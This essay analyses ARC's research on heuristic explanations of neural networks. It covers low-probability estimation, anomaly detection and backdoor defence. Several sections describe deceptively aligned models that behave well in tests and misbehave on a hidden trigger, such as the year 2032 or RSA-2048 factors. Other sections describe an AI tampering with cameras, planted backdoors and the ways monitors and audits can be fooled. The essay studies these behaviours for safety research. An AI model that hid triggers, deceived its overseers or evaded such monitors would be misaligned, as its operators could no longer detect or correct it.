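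The regularities that let an auditor predict overlaps also let an attacker predict them, perhaps without access to the network. In the synthetic experiments, 5% of attacks designed for one network worked on another when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 98% did when strong correlations had led both networks to the same arrangement of features.

To estimate how often a network fails under attack, the auditor would need a distribution that describes the attacker's choices, and under that distribution the active features and their overlaps are correlated by design. (Structure that someone has deliberately hidden in the weights is a separate problem.)

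### Why training might produce noise anyway

Physics offers a reason to expect randomness in trained networks. Imagine three magnets at the corners of a triangle, each of which can point up or down. Each pair has the least energy when its two magnets point in opposite directions, but at most two of the three pairs can do so at once. Physicists call this frustration. In a large lattice of such triangles, a huge number of arrangements share the lowest energy, and most of them look disordered.

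Superposition creates a similar conflict because there are too many features for every pair to be perpendicular. Many arrangements are about equally good, and training settles into one more or less by chance. Neither more data nor longer training can remove the resulting noise.

Interference behaves roughly like independent noise in a small network trained to clean up noisy, sparse inputs. The network has 3,072 features and 1,024 hidden neurons, and its training data are effectively unlimited. Each weight from a feature to a neuron ends up near one of a few values, with irregular scatter around each. The pattern of near-zero weights looks random. A comparable network with more neurons than features has no such scatter, and its weights take only five values.

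If the scatter is random, a researcher can replace it with a few statistics and study the larger structure separately. Physicists do this when they describe how impurities affect a metal without listing the position of every atom. Random scatter would justify the presumption of independence much better than ignorance does, because the randomness would have a known cause.

The evidence for this is still preliminary. The theory predicts that the scatter around each value follows a bell curve, but some of the clusters in the trained network appear to split in two. The features in the experiment are also all interchangeable, and no two occur together more often than they would by chance. The experiment shows that training need not create correlations when the data contain none. That result doesn't conflict with the clusters of related words that Prieto and colleagues found, since their data came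 from real text.

### Where the presumption has support

The presumption of independence has the most support for averages over random inputs when features are sparse and nearly uncorrelated. The frustrated network and the early-stopped toy network from Anthropic both look roughly random under these conditions. Small networks with few dimensions are an exception, because full training can arrange their features in regular patterns such as pentagons.

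For ordinary text, independence is a poor starting point unless the estimate first includes the main correlations between features. Results from GPT-2 suggest that treating the remaining interference as noise is then reasonable for average effects, but I would not extend this to rare failures. Clusters of related features could make an estimate based on independence far too low, and a ceiling on overlaps could make it far too high, so an auditor can't assume the estimate is conservative. The presumption of independence has no support for inputs chosen by an opponent.

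None of these studies compared a predicted rate of false readings with an observed one. The word network from Prieto and colleagues would allow this comparison, because its 10,000 directions are known and about 180,000 passages were held back from training. Reading every direction on every passage would give about 1.8 billion readings, enough to measure a failure rate of one in ten million. Researchers could first predict the rate by presuming that all overlaps are independent, then account for correlations between words and see how much closer the prediction comes to the observed rate.

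## Does every regularity have an explanation, and can it be found?

An auditor who presumes that overlaps are independent relies on two claims. The first is that whenever a network departs from the default estimate by more than chance would explain, there is a reason that someone could write down. The second is that people or programs can find this reason without too much time or computation.

If networks could behave surprisingly for no statable reason, it would never be safe to presume that leftover interference is independent. In the running example, false readings might be 500 times as common as estimated without any statable pattern in the overlaps. A heuristic estimator changes its answer only when it is given an argument, so nothing could correct the estimate. A long search that found no pattern would not be reassuring. The auditor would be no better off if a reason existed but took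 a thousand times as long to find as the network took to train.

### The no-coincidence principle

The claim that regularities have explanations comes from mathematics. In a 2023 paper on why mathematicians believe statements they can't prove, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers proposed that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics always has a reason. This is the no-coincidence principle. For example, if 11% of the first trillion digits of π were zeros, mathematicians would not attribute it to chance.

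ARC extends the principle to everything a computer can calculate. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence and returned to lead ARC in August 2026, gives the example of someone who expects simulated billiard balls to spread evenly over the table but finds more of them on one side. He argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the system well enough for their calculations to roughly match the experiment. Neural networks are the main exception, since nobody can calculate from a large language model's weights how often it will solve a simple kind of maths problem. Christiano thinks networks differ from other systems only in being far more complicated.

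The principle allows default estimates to be wrong. For example, one might presume that whether a number has an even or odd count of prime factors is unrelated to the answer for any other number. Nobody has proved this, and ARC doesn't predict that anyone will. It claims only that if the presumption is false, some argument exists that would correct the estimate.

The principle also allows for luck. Ten bits can specify 1,024 different possibilities, so if each has a 1% probability, about ten of them will happen by chance. The principle requires an explanation only when an event that takes n bits to specify has a probability far below 1 in 2ⁿ.

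The evidence for the principle comes mostly from examples. David Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and then wrote a series of posts criticizing its plans, which ARC has recommended to its readers. He recalls that the researchers went through many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find an informal argument not much more complicated than the statement itself. However, this sample is biased in the principle's favour, because a result becomes famous partly because people find reasons to believe it.

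Matolcsi's most worrying exception is the Hadamard conjecture, the claim that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, whose rows are all perpendicular. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but the ARC researchers found no simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple reason why it is true.

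### A conjecture about circuits

In 2025, Neyman turned a restricted form of the principle into a precise conjecture in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every possible output comes from exactly one input. A circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

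If n = 20, the circuit handles 60 bits, and about 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of ending in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million exceptions to property P. The chance of no exceptions would be about e^(−1,000,000), or 1 in 10^450,000. If each gate acts on three bits, there are at most about 10^91,000 circuits with 10,000 gates, far too few for us to expect even one to have property P by luck.

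Some circuits have the property for simple reasons. If a circuit's only change to the last bit is to flip it once, an input that ends in 0 always produces an output that ends in 1.

The conjecture is that all such circuits have a reason, in the following sense. There is an efficient algorithm, called a verifier, that receives a circuit and a string of advice and either accepts or rejects, such that:

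- for every circuit with property P, some reasonably short advice makes the verifier accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, and "reasonably short" means the same for the length of the advice.

The second condition separates an explanation from a proof. A proof checker must never accept a circuit that lacks the property. If an efficient verifier met that standard, every search problem with no solution would have a short proof that it has none. That would mean NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Neyman's verifier can make mistakes as long as it rejects nearly all random circuits, whatever advice comes with them. The advice only has to identify something about the circuit that random circuits lack.

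Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Neyman reports that when ARC experimented with small circuits that had the property, it was obvious from looking at them why they had it. This is mild support, since small circuits have little room for structure that is hard to see. ARC had earlier considered the number of triangles in a random graph. The principle held there, and Hilton says two colleagues extended the result to larger polygons and to permanents. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to be a real test.

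*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a follow-up post, proves that, given a further assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies versions with arbitrarily low error rates. But the verifier's running time can't grow too slowly as the error rate falls. Otherwise one could choose an error rate below one over the number of circuits, and the verifier would never be wrong. That would bring back the implausible conclusion about short proofs.

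Some people outside ARC are sceptical of the principle. The informal notes *refuting NCP* predict that it will hold for many compressible systems for uninteresting reasons, but that it will not hold in general.

Even a proof of the conjecture would not directly establish anything about trained networks. ARC has sketched a similar conjecture for transformers, in which the surprising property is that a trained network predicts text far better than a random one. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes random wide networks as the baseline, which is needed because behaviour is surprising only relative to what a random member of the same class would do.

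### Reasons that mix logic and statistics

The principle changed one critic's mind about whether heuristic arguments make sense. The critic, who wrote *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, had spent about three months on a work trial at ARC and left thinking the whole idea was confused. ARC wanted a single language for proofs and statistical estimates. Its favourite example, the twin primes, involves both, but the critic saw this as an accident, just as DNA interests both chemists and information theorists without anyone concluding that there must be a combined theory of chemistry and information.

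After a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the critic partly withdrew the charge. A full list of reasons why a circuit might behave surprisingly, for example by always having 0 as its last output bit, would have to include both partly statistical reasons and mathematical ones. A partly statistical reason is that the bit depends on only three of the inputs. These have eight combinations, so a random rule would give 0 for all of them with a probability of 1 in 256, which is much higher than the probability for a random function of 60 inputs. Another circuit might output 1 only if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the output is always 0, and the reason is mathematical.

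The critic still thinks that ARC's ambitions go too far. Mathematics contains true statements that have no proof, so the principle must fail if it covers a wide enough range of computations. Checking every input settles the question for a single circuit, so this difficulty concerns circuits of unlimited size. Cryptography is the more practical problem, because a program can work on encrypted data in such a way that no one without a secret key could discover why it behaves as it does. The critic would like ARC to focus less on universal principles and more on particular systems.

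A secret key is not a counterexample to Neyman's conjecture, because the key could serve as the advice. The conjecture requires only that the advice exists, but an auditor also has to obtain it.

### Building the explanation during training

ARC proposes to build the explanation while the network is training. One reason is indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to rewrite any program so that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe this is possible. If a network's weights were obfuscated, studying the finished network would be hopeless. But during training, structure enters the weights in small steps, and a program with access to every step could record each piece as it formed. For example, when a Go-playing network learned to favour certain moves in certain positions, the program would also add that rule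 to the explanation.

ARC states this as a variant of the matching sampling principle, its conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. A training algorithm T uses a string of random bits s to set the starting weights and the order of the examples, then outputs trained weights. An explaining algorithm E receives the same s and returns the advice, so it can follow everything T does. E may take at most a constant multiple of T's running time. With E's advice, the estimator must match sampling on average over s. If E takes as long as T, the computation needed for training doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

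The estimator doesn't have to be able to check the advice. Suppose T tries many sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E has observed the search and can report this, but there is no short way to demonstrate it. ARC allows the estimator to rely on E's report without checking it, because the guarantee covers T and E as a pair. If the advice had to be checkable, the estimator's running time would have to increase by a factor equal to the size of the network, which is at least a trillion for a model with a trillion weights. An auditor who receives only a finished network and its advice therefore has to trust whoever ran E.

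Matolcsi also raises a practical difficulty. A company may keep building on a base model it trained years earlier, when nobody was recording an explanation. He believes ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### Trained weights as a typical random draw

ARC's successful estimates for random networks depend on the weights being random, and trained weights are not. For trained networks, ARC suggests that the advice could describe a more structured distribution, chosen so that the trained weights look like a typical draw from it.

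In the earlier case, the 10,000 features in the running example form 1,000 groups of ten with overlaps of 0.1. This would be a coincidence of more than 200,000 bits if the directions were drawn at random. A simple recipe would produce this arrangement: draw a random direction for each group, then give each feature a direction that is mostly random but leans slightly towards its group's. Listing which features belong to which group takes about 88,000 bits. Given the recipe and the list, the directions are unremarkable. An estimator that started from this recipe would include the correlation that raises the rate of false readings, without any further facts about individual overlaps.

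ARC connects this idea to a measure called sophistication. A random string has about the highest possible Kolmogorov complexity, since no short program outputs it, but there is nothing in it to understand. Sophistication counts only the part of the description that captures structure, so a random string has almost none. In the example with groups, the recipe and the list are the structure, and the remaining details of the 10,000 directions are noise.

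ARC has outlined how an estimator might use compression directly. A set of weights is efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can rebuild it in time proportional to its size. Researchers would first find an estimator that works without advice for all weights that are not efficiently compressible. For weights that are, the advice would be such a program. The estimator would check that the program rebuilds the weights, then analyse the program instead. ARC hopes that any structure that could mislead an estimator would also allow a shorter description, so that a fully compressed network would have no such structure left.

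ARC has since noted a flaw involving one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A network could begin by applying such a function to its own weights and use the results as its feature directions. The directions might fall into neat groups while the weights look random. A short description of the directions wouldn't help anyone rebuild the weights, since that would mean reversing the function. The estimator would therefore treat the network as unstructured and get the wrong answer.

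In that case, the output of the one-way function is the useful thing to compress. Training is unlikely to produce a literal example of this, but a method meant for every network has to handle such cases. Someone still has to work out which intermediate results to compress.

### Training only the second layer

ARC's network with one very wide hidden layer shows why tracking low-order cumulants isn't enough. Only the second layer of weights is trained. It combines the hidden neurons into a single number, which a final activation function turns into the output.

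If the second layer were random too, the number would be a sum of many weakly related terms, so it would be close to normally distributed. Training can instead produce weights that make most of these terms cancel and leave one pattern. Suppose the number is close to x₁x₂x₃, the product of three independent inputs that are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

This product also has mean 0 and variance 1, but its fourth cumulant is 24 and its sixth is 3,000, whereas both are zero for a normal variable. If we add 1,000 independent products of this kind and rescale the total to variance 1, the fourth cumulant is 0.024 and the sixth is 0.003. Higher cumulants matter less and less for the sum, so an estimator can safely stop early, but they grow for the single product.

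| Cumulants used | Estimated average after a final ReLU |
|---|---|
| Up to second order | 0.399 |
| Up to fourth order | 0 |
| Up to sixth order | 4.99 |
| True average | 0.254 |

Correcting for the fourth cumulant improved the estimate in the earlier example with two neurons. Here the same correction makes the estimate worse, and the next correction makes it worse still.

A better description exists, because x₁x₂x₃ is a polynomial with a single term. ARC's proposed advice for this kind of network is a list of polynomial coefficients. If the hidden layer is wide enough for the accuracy required, the advice can hold all the coefficients that matter, and ARC believes a program could learn them during training. When ARC described this work in 2025, it hadn't yet handled the case where both layers are trained.

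### Facts that come from the world

In all these cases, the inputs come from a known formula. Language models instead learn from text, and Matolcsi fears that ARC's plan is most likely to fail there. If a model continues "Barack" with "Obama", the full explanation lies in American political history, not in the weights. Anyone explaining the model has to treat the pairing as a brute fact, which he calls an empirical regularity. But if they may also treat "the model behaves well whenever we test it" as a brute fact, the explanation is useless for safety. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities may be treated this way.

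One defender replied that training already solves a similar problem. Nobody tells a network which facts to memorise and which to derive from something more general, yet it learns a workable mixture, and a program that searches for explanations could inherit the same choices. Matolcsi wasn't persuaded, because training favours whatever helps the model predict, while an explanation would have to cover deception even when that didn't improve the model's predictions.

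He also worried that the search could use up its resources before it reached anything relevant to safety. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. An explanation that connected the two facts would be better by most standards, but a program rewarded for finding it might use all its resources rediscovering Newton's physics.

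In 2026, Christiano answered that ARC's plans had changed enough to avoid both problems. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone. In chess, the value of a queen follows from the rules and the players' strategies, so an estimator should be able to deduce how much losing one reduces the chance of winning. ARC allows brute facts only about the data, and prefers the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, so it would have to follow from simpler facts.

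There would also be no need to choose which behaviours to explain. A model with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation, about as large as the model, that covers the structure the model has learned. The estimator would work out unimportant details when someone asked about them, and would get more accurate the longer it ran.

This plan is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised, but it relies on estimators that nobody has yet built for trained networks. Christiano acknowledges that the changes move the difficulty to earlier steps. He also accepts that someone must still choose which facts about the data to include, and he proposes including roughly those the model itself could have learned.

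ARC argues that data can be treated differently from networks because training may have optimised a network to fool people, while data has not been optimised that way unless someone has tampered with it. ARC therefore accepts sampling for learning about the inputs but not for learning about the model.

This can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the inputs have a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0, and the network fails when the input is above 3. The true failure rate is 0.135%. With 1,000 inputs, counting failures gives an estimate that is typically off by 86% of the true rate. Using the same inputs to estimate the mean, and then calculating the failure rate from it, gives an estimate that is typically off by about 10% of the true rate. This improvement depends on the assumption that the inputs are normally distributed. If extreme inputs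 are more common than in a normal distribution, the calculated rate will be too low, however many samples are used to estimate the mean.

Some of Matolcsi's other objections concern systems that act in the world. If a model succeeds because it uses a calculator or a search engine, an explanation of its success has to include facts about those tools. Christiano would represent these facts with models trained to predict what the tools do.

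Explanations based on goals are harder to deal with. We expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. Matolcsi expects explanations of a world full of agents to need steps like this. But if an AI guards a diamond that people can check on only through cameras, the explanation "it is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" is true whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras. If the AI builds another AI and delegates the job to it, the explanation may have to rely on the second AI's goals in the same way. Christiano agrees that ARC's methods give no guarantee about AI systems built by other AI systems, and says those systems would need to be aligned too.

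Another ARC researcher had hoped to postpone questions about real data until there was a working theory for formal problems. After talking with colleagues, he agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application could avoid these questions, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

### How likely is it to work?

In August 2026, Christiano described ARC's programme as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives this less than even odds. His main evidence is that mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising facts by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. If that pattern holds for phenomena found by gradient descent, gradient descent should be able to find the explanations too.

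The comparison is imperfect because people working by hand discover only patterns simple enough for a person to notice, while gradient descent doesn't have this limit. Simpler patterns may also be easier to explain.

ARC's experience with very small networks isn't encouraging so far. Its researchers fell well short of fully explaining a network with only 432 parameters from its *AlgZoo* collection. The networks in the collection perform simple tasks on inputs from a known distribution, which avoids the difficulties of real data. The results are better evidence about what people can do than about the automated search that ARC has in mind, but no such search exists yet to test. ARC's most recent overview says, as its author's own view, that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

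Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems surpass people so broadly that the researchers' work becomes obsolete. These goals are to automatically and efficiently find explanations of models trained on real data, and to use those explanations for estimates that sampling can't provide. Matolcsi recalls that his colleagues used to give the plan a 10–20% chance. He puts it close to zero himself, though he thinks the work may still produce useful techniques.

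None of these numbers comes from a calculation, and Christiano, who leads the programme, gave his while recruiting staff for it. Even so, he considers it much more likely to fall short than to succeed. He also thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

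## What could an audit conclude from an argument that may be overturned?

Suppose ARC's methods worked and someone applied them to a network before its release. The auditor would receive an estimated probability, together with the explanation behind it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, lists what someone must specify beforehand: the distribution of inputs, the model, and a formal definition of the bad output. For the running example, the result would look like this:

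- **Estimate:** when ten random features are active, an inactive feature reads above 0.5 with probability 2.9 in 10 million.
- **Structure taken into account:** the average and spread of the overlaps between directions.
- **Presumed independent:** the overlaps of features that are active together.

The list of presumptions is short only because the example is small. In a real network, everything the explanation leaves out counts as presumed independent, so nobody could write the list. The auditor couldn't read the explanation either. ARC expects it to be written in a formal language, and perhaps to be as long as the network's weights and just as incomprehensible. The auditor would therefore have to rely on the estimator, whereas a mathematician can read the argument about twin primes and judge whether it is convincing.

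### What each kind of result permits

Suppose the auditor may approve the network only if fewer than 10 in a million readings of inactive features are false. The proof for this example showed that at most four in a million are, so the auditor can approve it. No later discovery about the overlaps could reverse that decision, because the proof already used all of them.

A million test readings with no false ones would also justify approval. They would put the rate of false readings below three in a million with 95% confidence, without any assumptions about what happens inside the network. The sample could still be unlucky, and both results could mislead if the real inputs differ from the specified ones.

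The heuristic estimate is the lowest of these figures, but it has no margin of error. The auditor can conclude from it only that nothing anyone has pointed out would bring the rate near the limit. The auditor can also calculate how much unnoticed structure would raise the rate to the limit of 1 in 100,000. By the earlier variance formula, a correlation of 0.04 between the active features' overlaps would be enough. This correlation is small but easy to look for, because it equals the average overlap between features that are active together. Each input contains 45 pairs of these features, so 100 inputs are enough to measure the average to within about 0.001. The auditor can therefore learn something about a very rare event from ordinary inputs, but would still miss a strong correlation that appears only on rare ones.

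An auditor can act more easily on a high estimate of the failure rate than on a low one. If the estimate is high, the auditor can delay approval and look for failures, and if it turns out to be wrong, the only harm is the delay.

### The case for guarantees

Some researchers think that only proof is good enough for very capable AI. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that even a superintelligent system can't do what is mathematically impossible, so proof offers protection that greater intelligence can't overcome. An untrusted AI could do the hard work of searching for a proof, because a simple program could check the result.

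The argument for requiring a proof is most persuasive when someone is working against the auditor. A heuristic estimate doesn't account for relations that nobody has pointed out, so an opponent has a reason to create one. A proved bound would still hold if they did.

Guarantees don't always require proofs about a network's weights. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The verifier might check the AI's proposed actions without examining its internal workings. Interference could then make the proposals worse, but an unsafe one would still have to pass the check. The guarantee depends on the quality of the world model and the specification.

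ARC replies that such proofs will usually be infeasible. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts the future by simulating physics in detail. ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove even that a diamond in the simulation will probably still be there a moment later, though it thinks a weaker kind of explanation should be possible. A verifier that used an equally detailed world model would face the same difficulty.

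This doesn't settle the disagreement, because the lack of a proof doesn't make a heuristic estimate more reliable. Someone who insists on guarantees can agree with ARC that proofs are difficult to find and conclude that nobody should deploy such systems yet.

### Catastrophes too rare to sample

One of the two uses ARC proposes for its explanations is estimating the probability of catastrophic outputs that are too rare to find by sampling. ARC imagines a catastrophe detector, perhaps built from several AI models, that classifies each output as catastrophic or not. One process searches for input distributions on which catastrophes are likely, and another trains the model to make those catastrophes unlikely.

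Ordinary adversarial training does something similar with individual bad inputs, but it can fail if nobody can find any. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* singles out as particularly dangerous the case of deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later.

Hilton gives the example of a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032, and misbehaves if it is. Testers could show it forged newspapers from 2032, but the model might detect a mistake, such as the wrong president. With a good estimator, they could instead randomise the president's name and any other details they can't predict. The estimator might identify three neurons that each check one detail, and calculate that the model misbehaves when all three fire. Testers could then learn of the danger even though nobody had produced a newspaper convincing enough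 to trigger the misbehaviour.

ARC's own example is the one in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so that its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. (The three million runs that ARC allows for estimating the separate rates are barely enough. Each condition would turn up about three times, and there is a 14% chance that at least one would not turn up at all.)

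Now suppose the conditions have a shared cause that makes all three true at once. If it is present on one input in ten million, the probability of a catastrophe is at least 10⁻⁷, or 100 billion times the estimate. Yet it accounts for only a tenth of the occurrences of each condition, so the three separate rates would look normal.

Much rarer shared causes matter too. If the shared cause has probability q, the probability of a catastrophe is about q + 10⁻¹⁸, so a cause present on one input in a trillion would make the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ a million times too low. The estimate is right to within a factor of two only if no shared cause has a probability above 10⁻¹⁸. From the separate rates alone, we can conclude only that the probability of a catastrophe is at most 10⁻⁶, since a catastrophe can't be more common than any of its conditions.

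ARC's example assumes that someone understands the model and the inputs well enough to know the conditions are independent. In Hilton's example, the conditions are independent on the testers' forged newspapers because the testers chose each detail separately, but in the real world they have an obvious shared cause, the arrival of 2032. The same model could have a tiny probability of misbehaving in the test and be almost certain to misbehave a few years later. Such an estimate is more useful as a warning about the model's internal workings than as a forecast.

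### Matolcsi's objections to the estimates

In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi is pessimistic about forecasts for real inputs. He imagines an AI that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together about 8 times in a trillion. But if one extremely untrue prompt in ten also has the other two properties, the rate is 2 in 100,000, which is 2.5 million times higher. A sample of 10,000 prompts would probably still contain no example. This correlation comes from what people write, so studying the weights may not reveal it.

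According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that the estimate only needs to account for what the model has learned. If the model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, the explanation should include that fact; if it hasn't, the explanation can leave it out. Matolcsi calls this reasonable but says it leaves little hope of predicting ordinary misbehaviour, because a model usually hasn't learned how often an odd prompt will make it misbehave.

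He also found it unclear what it means for a model to "know" a probability. It might mean that a scheming model has its own estimate of how often it will get a chance to act. If so, he doesn't see how passing distributions through the network's layers would help an auditor extract that estimate, which the model would try to hide.

He is more hopeful about using the estimate as a training signal, where it only has to show which changes make the model safer. Even then, someone has to describe a realistic distribution on which the model might misbehave, even if they can't identify a single bad input. The estimate also has to be very reliable, since training might otherwise exploit its errors instead of making the model safer.

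Testers may be unable to include some triggers in any distribution they construct. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has been able to factor. Testers who guess the factors have practically no chance of including the right ones, so the training signal would be too weak to distinguish from noise.

Hilton suggests that testers might not need to produce such inputs. They could describe a distribution implicitly, for example as all the inputs that a certain hash function turns into a long string of zeros, and a good estimator might be able to work from that description. ARC likewise requires a solution's search to cover distributions that nobody can sample from, including ones that contain the correct factors. Matolcsi knew of no proposed method that meets this requirement.

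His biggest worry is that the estimates may be impossible to make. Suppose we give a chatbot ten random words from the dictionary and want to estimate how likely it is to write at least 100 words that end in a threat to kill the user. It could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. When he wrote this, ARC's main experimental result was the one on tiny transformers, in which importance sampling did better. ARC has since beaten sampling on rare events in wide random networks, but not in trained language models.

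### Flagging an unusual reason

The other proposed use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an input when the usual explanation does not account for the model's behaviour on it. It is meant to catch catastrophic outputs that the model's catastrophe detector classifies as harmless. If a clever model could produce such outputs, even perfect estimates would be of little use without a way to catch them.

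ARC illustrates the idea with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. In a trusted set of examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. Researchers find an explanation for the model's predictions, roughly that the cameras keep picking up light from the same stable arrangement of atoms. Then a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, so the video looks the same but the explanation no longer applies.

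This method looks for unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. The model might process a strange input in the usual way, or an ordinary one in an unusual way. The method compares the model's output on a new input with its average output, and estimates how much of the difference comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in the trusted examples.

In the running example, a present feature gives a reading of about 1, but an absent one can too if the ten features that overlap with it most are active. A later layer that receives only the reading can't distinguish the two cases. Someone who splits the reading into the feature's own contribution and the interference can see that, in the second case, the feature contributed nothing and the interference is more than ten times its usual size.

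ARC hopes that the same approach would expose a deceptively aligned model. While the model is being honest, its answers vary with its beliefs about the world, but once it turns against its operators, they also vary with its strategy. A monitor that detected this change could stop the model for retraining, although ARC warns that even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe in some situations. ARC would also use the monitor in training, penalising the model for catastrophic outputs and for outputs that look safe for an unusual reason.

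Matolcsi doubts that anyone can define the "usual reason" suitably. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he imagines a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, and an AI that saves the diamond by building a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe for a reason that never appeared in the examples, so the monitor would probably raise a false alarm. His colleagues expected false alarms only in cases this outlandish, but he thought a robber with a new type of drill might be enough to cause one.

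Under a looser definition, a real betrayal could go undetected. A scheming AI may have behaved well in training because that helped it gain power in the long run, and it would be acting for the same reason when it betrays its operators.

ARC's proposed solution relies on the fact that half-finished tampering tends to leave inconsistent evidence. If we delete half the actions of an AI that honestly guards the diamond, a robber may steal it, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If we delete half the actions of an AI that tampers with the cameras, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault.

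Matolcsi calls this a clever idea but points out that it would also flag an honest AI that protects the cameras from a robber. If half the AI's actions were deleted, the robber would tamper with some of the cameras, and the cameras would then show different things. ARC had no solution to this. Matolcsi was also unsure why the test needs heuristic explanations, since researchers could try deleting or disturbing parts of a model's input without them.

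An ARC researcher who replied to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the first post in Matolcsi's series, counted false alarms and estimates "lost in the noise" among the most serious objections. The researcher sees the two uses mainly as test cases, and considers it more important to develop a theory of heuristic arguments that applies convincingly to neural networks, which would probably be useful for something.

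ARC's latest overview, which gives one researcher's personal view, describes mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and mostly set aside for now. Nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise conjecture. Other researchers have tested simpler versions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes detectors that use a model's internal features to flag cases unlike those seen in training, and reports that they can work very well on some tasks. This suggests that unusual processing sometimes leaves detectable traces, but the detectors don't use the kind of explanation ARC has in mind.

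### Behaviour that someone has hidden

A network can also contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has planted to appear only on a particular input, called the trigger. An auditor might have to search a finished network for a backdoor without seeing the trigger. A monitor might instead check whether each input is a trigger as it arrives. ARC expects the monitor's task to be "radically easier".

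Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by running the classifier. For some simple kinds of network, examining the weights and the training data doesn't help either.

In those cases, a heuristic estimator that receives only the weights can't find the backdoor. If its estimates reliably differed between the clean network and the altered one, the estimator would be an efficient test, which the theorem rules out. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a low estimate that a network from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor.

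*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a 2024 paper from ARC, studies the monitor's task. An attacker changes a function so that it behaves differently on one randomly chosen trigger but the same on almost all other inputs. The defender receives a function and an input and must decide whether the input is the trigger.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend essentially on how varied the possible functions are. The VC dimension measures this variety, and it also determines how many examples a learner needs to identify a function approximately. With limited computing power, an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The paper also shows that defence can be easier than learning for decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of simple tests.

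The paper shows that if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, as most cryptographers believe, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. We therefore probably can't expect a monitor to work for every conceivable network. But this worst-case result doesn't show that ordinary training hides behaviour as well as obfuscation does, or that a monitor would fail on the networks people actually train.

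### Who can check the explanation?

To handle hidden structure, ARC proposes recording the advice while the network trains and letting the estimator rely on it unchecked. Checking the advice can take much more computation, as in an extreme example from ARC. Suppose every possible setting of the weights gives an unrelated random function, and someone chooses the setting whose average output is furthest from one half. If the weights take up b bits, there are 2ᵇ settings. The most extreme of that many draws is typically about √(1.4b) standard deviations from the expected value, or 37 for b = 1,000. An estimator that didn't rely on a report of this search would start with a squared error roughly b times larger than chance would produce, and would need about b times as much computation to make up for it.

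It may be reasonable for a developer who runs both the training program and the explaining program to trust the advice. An outside auditor who receives only the weights and the advice has less reason to trust it, because the auditor doesn't know whether the stated training program produced those weights or whether the explaining program ran unaltered. A developer could also delete the part of the advice that describes a trigger. The estimator would then treat the relevant parts of the network as unrelated, as it does by default when the advice doesn't mention a relationship.

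An audit's conclusion can be wrong even with accurate advice if the developer chooses which network to submit. Suppose the estimate is badly wrong for one training run in 1,000. A developer who trains 1,000 networks has a 63% chance of getting at least one such run, and might submit it because its estimated failure rate is the lowest. ARC's guarantee doesn't prevent this because it covers the average run.

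Auditors could compare the estimates with test results for common events. This would expose an explanation that gets ordinary behaviour wrong, but could easily miss one that omits a rare trigger. They could also rerun the training and the explaining with the recorded random choices, and check that they get the same weights and advice. This would take as much compute as the original run and work only if the developer had recorded every step exactly, whereas checking a proof would require only the proof and the weights.
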